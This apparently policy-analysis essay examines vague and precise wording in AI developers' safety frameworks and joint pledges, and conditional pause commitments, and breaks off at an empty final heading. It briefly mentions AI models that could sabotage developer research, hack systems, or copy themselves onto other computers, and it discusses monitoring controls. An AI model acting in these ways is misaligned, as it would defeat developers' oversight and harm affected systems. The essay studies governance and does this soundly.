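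Precise rules can misfire even in better-understood fields. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three possible rules for when airline pilots should retire. The first grounds everyone at 60. Anyone can understand it, but it stops many pilots who could safely continue and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This is close to the real aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways. The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. These might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

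Diver thinks some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If healthy pilots are exempt from the age limit, for example, someone still has to decide what counts as healthy. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and an exact fitness test (his example is lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes) has little to do with flying.

The same thing could happen to a safety framework. A company might promise that its filters will block 99 of 100 listed requests for weapons information. A year later, attackers have learned to split a dangerous question into a dozen harmless ones, and the best defence is to watch for suspicious accounts. The company's engineers still have to spend their time on the filters to meet the promise. The company could keep the promise and have worse protection, or drop it and face headlines about a broken pledge.

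Adding this risk to the earlier example changes what an honest company would choose. Consider a company that would never release a model before its safeguards were ready, even without a pledge. It has no breach to hide, so the precise pledge is worth the full 20 and the vague one the full 15. Now suppose the precise test has a one-in-ten chance of delaying a safe model, a delay that would lose the company 100. The value of the precise pledge drops to 10, so the company prefers the vague one. It would do so whenever the chance of a false alarm was above 5 percent.

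Uncertainty about risk doesn't excuse every vague word in a framework, though. A company can be unsure how dangerous a model is and still know who will make the release decision, which outsiders will see the test results and how soon it will publish them. Since frameworks already provide for updates, a company could also publish a provisional numerical threshold with a date for reviewing it. Everyone would learn something even if the threshold turned out to be wrong. But critics may treat any revision as a retreat, even when the new threshold is better. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to avoid numbers that comes more from fear of embarrassment than from scientific uncertainty.

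### Telling self-interest from honest uncertainty

Readers can rarely tell from a vague sentence alone why it is vague. Thomas's *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023), a guide for lawyers, recommends vague wording if it brings a strategic advantage, or if precise wording would give away confidential information, send a bad signal, or introduce serious errors or omissions. Diver, writing about government agencies, gives two likely causes of badly drafted rules: officials lack information, or they want something different from what society wants. Both causes could apply to an AI company at once, even in one sentence, but several observations would help to tell them apart.

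The easiest evidence of a company's motive to check is where the vague words appear. If the company is honestly unsure about the science, they should appear mostly in thresholds and risk estimates, while deadlines, reporting duties and the names of decision-makers should be exact. It is hard to blame immature science for vague wording about when a report will be published. A company acting out of self-interest would be vague wherever a clear promise might hurt it.

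Changes to the wording over time can also suggest why it was vague. If the company was honestly uncertain, the wording should become more exact, and sometimes stricter, as tests improve. A self-interested company would tend to loosen a threshold as its next model approached it. The timing alone doesn't prove self-interest, because a company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. It would help to know whether the company explained the change and showed its evidence before it had the new model's results.

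Internal documents could show that a company is less uncertain than its public wording suggests, for example if staff use a numerical cut-off where the public text says "significant". The company may have an innocent reason for keeping the number private, such as not telling attackers which tests it relies on, but it could still show the number to an auditor.

The company's decisions in borderline cases would also be evidence. If it were applying a vague standard honestly, some close calls should go against release. Ten evenly balanced cases would all favour release by chance only about once in a thousand times. To check this, outsiders would need a record of the cases, and someone other than the company would have to judge which ones were evenly balanced.

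Whether a company lets someone else interpret its words may be the best clue to why it left them vague. Suppose it keeps the vague pledge from the example but asks an independent panel to decide what "adequate" means, and this raises the chance of proving a breach from one in ten to eight in ten. For the company that would release early, the pledge's value falls from 13.5 to 3. The company that would always wait still gets 15, minus any loss from the panel's mistakes. An honest company therefore loses much less than a dishonest one by accepting outside interpretation, and it can do so without first knowing the right number.

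## Which vague terms do the current safety frameworks and joint pledges contain?

If companies used vague wording mainly because they were unsure of the science, they would be vague about dangers and safeguards but exact about dates and decision-makers. Anthropic roughly follows this pattern. It sets a vague standard for safeguards, calling for a "strong argument" that they work, but an exact schedule for reporting on its models' risks, promising a report every three to six months. OpenAI's standard for safeguards is also vague, requiring that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company has been less definite about who reviews its decisions.

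Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still used it on 12 November. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

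### Thresholds

One of Anthropic's four capability thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but it gives no similar guidance on what counts as significant help or serious potential.

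The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is more exact, mainly because of its footnotes. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "well-resourced" could mean millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" could mean hundreds, and the weapon's consequences would be at least comparable to COVID-19's. The suggested baseline, also in the footnotes, is the best AI available in 2023, so that it doesn't rise with each new release. Some cases are still borderline, such as a model that can design a weapon and plan its production but is little help in spreading it.

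The definition for models that might sabotage their developer's work contains the terms "highly relied on", "extensive access", "moderate capacity" and "plausible". This vagueness doesn't obviously favour the company, because sabotage only has to be plausible for the threshold to apply.

Anthropic has worked hardest on the threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

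Anthropic has to make several judgments to apply the twofold threshold. It has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. It must also consider it "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

The threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. In a share prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, which Zinner quotes, the company said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. If the threshold had depended only on observation, the company could have waited. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they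 haven't seen, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic had not made public.

The observed figures were also hard to judge. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's numbers and thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

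OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to the paraphrase in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Whether a target counts as well protected is a matter of degree.

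OpenAI made that question matter less by acting before it had an answer. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical. A company gains less from a threshold with many borderline cases if doubt is enough to trigger safeguards. A superseded edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly let a model keep ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

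### Tests

Anthropic now says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy, from September 2023, was more specific. It included testing every three months, using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and leaving a sixfold margin between the tested model and a dangerous one.

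Anthropic could use these details to find its own breaches. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best answer. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexible policies. The next version extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed percentage and margin with general requirements.

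Anthropic had a reasonable case for dropping the margin, because it couldn't confidently predict with its techniques how much more computing power would make a model dangerous. It defended the longer interval as a way to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. But under the current wording, an outsider would struggle to make a similar list of lapses, even if the testing were better.

OpenAI's August statement on Astra uses similarly flexible wording. OpenAI did not rule out the Critical level because "preliminary evaluations" had shown "strong enough performance", as quoted by Help Net Security. The statement gave no score or pass mark.

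### Safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The phrase is vague and ambiguous. Minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" suggests that the company can stop once the risk is small enough. If another month of work would halve the remaining risk, the company would have to do it under the first reading but might not have to under the second.

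OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company gives no maximum probability for such harm once safeguards are in place. One executive might accept a chance of one in a thousand and another might insist on one in a million, and both could call the risk sufficiently minimised.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision had "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post responding to the change, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally omit any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism of the safeguards standard is fair, but the framework still commits OpenAI to having some safeguards before it releases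 a High-capability model.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that each developer provide a "strong argument", for example that small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and in an appendix it makes some further promises depend on competitors. It stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid".

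Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were firmer than the February 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that those versions tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the rewrite "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

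That description does not fit all of version 3.4. For the more basic weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep filters "at least as robust as" the first ones it deployed for this purpose. A tester with access to both could compare the old and new filters by running the same attacks against each, without deciding what level of protection is adequate. The comparison could still be unclear if the new filters stopped more attacks of one kind and fewer of another. Anthropic also recommends security "roughly in line with" level 4 on a scale for protecting model weights from RAND, a research organisation, so readers can at least look up what the level means.

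Anthropic's most precise safeguard targets are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 for bypassing the company's own weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with outsiders' findings from April to September. The goal had a date and a test, although Anthropic judged the result itself. The policy, however, gives no dates for the measures that should follow once the automated-research threshold is reached, such as keeping logs of "all critical AI-development activities".

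Three other developers' frameworks from 2025 had quite different wording:

- xAI's version of August 2025 came closest to a rule. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests.
- Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 made release depend on whether a governance body within the company judged the case for a model's safety adequate.
- Meta's version of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only made an attack easier could fall below that level.

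All three companies may have changed this wording since.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one of the people who decide whether to release a model also decides what the policy's vague words mean.

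The company might argue that a model adds little to the risks that other developers' models already create. If that argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves. Unlike the vague terms in the thresholds, "major" affects who makes the decision. If the chief executive considers the argument's role minor, the decision stays with the chief executive and the officer.

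Anthropic must also arrange a full external review if a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides that they remove information "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. In its November filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met without attributing the crossing to any current model, so it is unclear whether the policy now requires a review or requires one only when a specific model qualifies. The trust can settle the matter in practice, since it can request a review at any time.

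Most of the numbers in the policy concern procedure. Anthropic must ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, and it must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. The 200-employee minimum is new in version 3.4. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report, and they now get a lightly redacted one. The new clause is therefore more exact, but it gives fewer people full access. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

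Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes a safety review before each new stage, in which staff judge whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. "May be" could mean that the group reviews only some cases, or just that it has the authority to review them. Under either reading, an outsider cannot tell which decisions must go to the group.

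The same post describes current practice more exactly. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and it considers training without live internet access "the responsible approach". A single live connection during training would be a departure from that approach. But OpenAI says it believes the approach is right "based on the current state" of research and security, which leaves it room to change the approach later.

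### Changing the text

Under Anthropic's revision clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a list of differences. The company must publish by the day the change takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The clause also doesn't prevent a new text from applying to a model already in testing.

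Anthropic has used the clause often, issuing nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.1 fixed an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. The policy had described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first meaning.

Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, but AI tools kept it at the normal rate. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with having no AI, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

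A critic could see this as narrowing a threshold just before reaching it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against that suspicion. However, the declaration burdened the company less than it would have under a policy that required a pause.

Commentators disagree about how much the revision clause weakens the whole policy. Thezvi argued that the policy ultimately depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the February rewrite, replied that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments. It conceded that readers could easily have taken the earlier versions as more binding. Both accept that the policy can be revised, but the defence makes the February change look smaller.

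Version 2 of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. In August 2026, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, more than a year after OpenAI had removed it.

Companies can also make their practices stricter before they change their written commitments. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the safety standards it requires before training and delayed its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".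 Until the companies formalize these measures, they can reverse them without breaking a written commitment.

### The three joint pledges

The White House commitments of July 2023 are narrow in scope and loosely worded. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The phrase "more powerful overall" is hard to apply to a model that is better at coding but worse at chemistry. The promise of outside testing "in part" is also vague.

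The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain the strongest promise in the three pledges. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The second part is worded as a flat prohibition, but each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them high enough may never have to stop.

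The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026 is more about organisation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four points. Each company will:

- put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways"
- empower an internal team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended"
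- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same question
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports.

The promise about hacking commits each company to having robust controls to prevent it, although the word "ensure" makes the promise sound absolute. After an attack, a company could say that its controls were robust but had failed in an unusual case. The text also leaves open whether a model entering a system "in unintended ways" means ways unintended by the developer, the user or the system's owner.

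The phrase "as intended" matters even more in the clauses on auditing. A company might intend its monitoring software to examine one in ten of its models' actions. If the software does so reliably, the auditor can report that the controls work as intended, even if one in ten is far too few. The auditor could also criticise the design, but the clauses don't require it. None of the four points sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company must hold back a model.

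The Cato Institute praises the companies' duties as clear, a view that is easiest to defend for organisational duties such as the board committee. It criticises the text for leaving open when and how the government may intervene. It welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, which it thinks avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

Critics are more concerned with what the pledge will change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but argues that a pledge built on "believe" and "should" won't slow companies down while they gain more from racing ahead than they lose from safety failures. A clearly worded pledge could have the same weakness, so the critics and Cato can both be partly right.

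### Are joint texts vaguer?

The table compares the two current frameworks with the three pledges. "No commitment" means that the pledge does not settle the point.

| Text | Capability threshold | Deciding test | Safeguards | Who decides on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Standard, with some numbers | Standard | Standard: "strong argument" | Rule: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
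| OpenAI, April 2025 | Standard | Standard | Standard: "sufficiently minimize" | Rule: company leadership, with advice |
| White House, 2023 | No commitment | Standard: outside testing "in part" | Standard | No commitment |
| Seoul, 2024 | Rule to set one, but each company chooses it | No commitment | Standard: "adequately mitigated" | No commitment |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | No commitment | No commitment | Standard: "robust" controls | No commitment, but a rule on board oversight |

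On safeguards, the joint texts are about as vague as the companies' own. Proving that a risk was not "sufficiently" minimised would be no easier than proving that controls were not "robust". The joint pledges differ more in how much they leave out. Anthropic's definition of accelerated AI research has more vague words than the whole four-point commitment of 2026, but it also contains more that outsiders can dispute, including a number, a baseline and a stated way to calculate it.

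Joint pledges can be firmer than a company's own framework. At least on paper, the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control is firmer than anything in Anthropic's current plan for itself.

The 2026 pledge partly fits the three-bloc example, in which rivals reject every precise text that favours one of them. Each AI developer can set up a board committee at a similar cost, whereas a shared test or threshold might hold back one company's models and not another's. But the example would lead us to expect a vague clause on the disputed point, and the pledge mostly has no clause on it. Leaving the point out may be even easier than agreeing on vague wording when no vote is needed and any company can refuse to sign.

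## What happens when a safety promise depends on what competitors do?

If a developer restrains itself, alone or under a joint pledge, its rivals may not do the same. Several developers have therefore made their promises depend on what other companies do.

### Conditions about a model and conditions about a rival

Most promises in a safety framework depend on what the company's own model can do, which the company can test. To apply a competitor clause, such as "we will do Y unless a rival does Z", the company must also find out what the rival is doing, and rivals usually want to keep their work secret.

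How hard it is to check whether a competitor has triggered an exception to a safety promise depends on the exception's condition. Suppose a company promises to keep a filter in place "unless a rival releases a model that scores above 60 percent on Test T". This condition is precise, and anyone who can use the rival's model can run the test. If the exception instead applies when a rival releases "a comparable model without comparable safeguards", outsiders might notice a missing filter, but they couldn't see how many people the rival employs to watch for suspicious accounts. An exception for when the company "no longer has a significant lead" is even harder to check, because the rival may have a better model that it hasn't released. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

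The company that made the promise usually decides whether the exception applies, so it can avoid an expensive safeguard by finding either that its own model is harmless or that a rival is reckless. Mistakes about rivals can also reinforce each other. If two developers each overestimate the other's recklessness, both can relax their safeguards, and each will then have real evidence that the other is reckless.

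### What the companies wrote

An early competitor clause worked in the opposite direction, obliging a company to hold back because of a rival's progress. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also depended on OpenAI accepting that the rival was safety-conscious, which a competitor may be reluctant to do.

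By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes the clause as permission to cut corners when others do, and omits all four conditions.

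Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, but OpenAI judges the other conditions itself. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival also sets a low minimum. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 9, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet this condition. A second careful developer with the same clause could do the same, so one careless release could leave the industry with no careful developers. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but each company could argue that its own cuts add little to a danger that already exists.

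Anthropic's earlier policies included a commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, but the 2024 version also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said its text created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

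Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. If a finding of danger means a ruinous pause, the people running the tests have a reason to find no danger, and removing the pause could make them more honest. But under the new condition, a company that would rather not pause has a reason to conclude that its lead isn't significant.

This kind of condition also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose a company is five months ahead and regards three months as a significant lead. If it pauses while its rivals keep working, it no longer has to pause after two months, whether or not it has fixed the problem. And if two companies were level but a year ahead of everyone else, neither would have to pause, because neither would have a significant lead over its closest rival.

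These cases are plausible. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's original pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers that pay for training wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

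Google DeepMind's condition was broader. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it didn't specify how many developers or how similar the protocols had to be. Meta's threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe can also make its commitment depend on competitors, though it doesn't mention them. Once a rival's model makes an attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it.

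### Two developers who would both rather pause

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told a Bloomberg interviewer that he thought he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too. In the clip, which Shapira replays in *Special Report*, he added that the coordination would be hard. Agreement about the goal may not be enough to bring about a pause.

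Developers A and B must each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developers A and B both prefer a joint pause (4 each) to a race (2 each), but the worst outcome for either is to pause alone (0). If A were sure that B would pause, A would pause too, since racing alone is worth only 3. If A were sure that B would race, A would race. If A thinks the chance that B will pause is p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore pause only if p is above two-thirds, which means it should race even if it thinks B is 60 percent likely to pause.

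Suppose two companies each publicly promise, "I will pause if you pause." If neither pauses, both have kept their promises, because neither condition has been met. They also keep their promises if both pause. A company breaks its promise only if it keeps racing while the other pauses.

The promises have some value, because if A trusted B's promise completely, it could pause first and B would have to follow. But A would need to know how soon B would stop, what B counted as a pause, and whether B would accept that A had really stopped. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do.

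Companies can avoid waiting for each other to stop first by agreeing on a date. Each could promise, "I will stop training new models on 1 March if you have signed this same sentence by 1 February." Everyone can see whether a company has signed, and once both have, a company that trains a new model in March has broken its word whatever the other one does. If nobody knows the right date in advance, the companies can instead agree on a trigger, such as a named laboratory's finding that any model can copy itself onto other computers. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from Astral Codex Ten, includes a proposal for the United States and China to agree on red lines that would start a pause and green lines that would end it.

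Even with a date, each company may fear that the other will cheat, but a verifier can reduce the harm to a company that pauses alone. Suppose an inspector would quickly report that B was still racing, so that A could resume before it fell far behind. If this raised the value to A of pausing alone from 0 to 1.5, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above one-third, rather than the two-thirds required without the inspector.

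Verification wouldn't be enough if racing while the other company paused were worth 5 instead of 3. Each company would then race even if it fully trusted the other, so the agreement would need a penalty of more than 1 as well as an inspector. It is unclear how well inspection would work between countries. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue thinks that monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped doesn't yet exist.

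Irving instead favours having one company pause first and resume if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and it can move staff to safety research and products rather than dismiss them. In the example, suppose both companies are racing, which gives A a value of 2, and a six-week pause would give A 1.7 if B ignored it and 4 if B joined. Pausing first is worthwhile if the chance of B joining is above about 13 percent, a much lower threshold than two-thirds, mainly because A risks only six weeks.

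### Would a lone pause make AI more dangerous?

The companies' main reason for not pausing alone is that less careful developers would take the lead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended a version of this argument in the autumn of 2026, when he opposed what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he wants careful companies to be ahead so that they can use their lead for safety work before a careless rival catches up.

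The argument can be correct, but it depends on several quantities that nobody knows well. Suppose a careful company has a 70 percent chance of being first to build a very powerful system, and its system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless rival has the other 30 percent chance, and its system would have a 20 percent chance of causing one. The overall risk of catastrophe is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 percent. The table shows how this risk changes if the careful company pauses alone to work on safety.

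| Case | Careful company's risk | Its chance of being first | Rival's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Long pause | 6% | 40% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Short pause | 8% | 65% | 20% | 12.2% |
| No pause, more careful rival | 10% | 70% | 12% | 10.6% |
| Long pause, more careful rival | 6% | 40% | 12% | 9.6% |

With these numbers, a long pause by one company raises the risk of a catastrophe only if its rival is much more dangerous, and even then a short pause lowers the risk. The example also assumes that the pause does not affect the rival, but supporters of pausing hope it would alarm governments or shame other companies into pausing too.

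Critics doubt that a company can be trusted to judge how much safer it is than its rivals. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's plan with an openly jingoistic call for America to win the race. He writes that the two are very different in tone, but in practice both call for the good guys to build dangerous AI first. Two developers could each sincerely believe they were the careful one, which would give both a reason to race.

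Other critics find the argument inadequate even if the company is right about its rivals. Irving says it works against an indefinite halt with no plan for what happens next, but not against a limited pause that ends if nobody follows. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the calculation on moral grounds. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

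Companies do sometimes slow down alone. In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, partly in response to the hacking abilities of its Astra model. 80,000 Hours calls the pause admirable and expensive, but adds that OpenAI later released Astra even though testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The episode suggests that a company can pause briefly despite competition, but that competition may limit how it acts on testers' findings.

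### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies described the problem of pausing alone in an open letter with 1,224 signatures (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

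Amodei did so on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
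3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the step involving evaluators, and it did so without conditions. The slowdown was in the other two steps, which needed other companies and governments to act. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* pointed out that an agreement between large competitors to restrict output can look like a cartel.

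Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

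Altman's reply is some evidence for Irving's approach, because an unconditional first move prompted a rival to match it within a day. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession for a company than stopping a training run, so the same method might not produce a joint pause.

The governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Without government support, nobody could accuse the companies of breaking the parts of the plan that depended on it.

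Some critics thought the conditions were convenient for Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Marcus had made a similar complaint in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, about an Anthropic statement on having the "option" to pause. He thought the company would probably never use that option and would keep pointing to less cautious competitors.

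### What followed by December 2026

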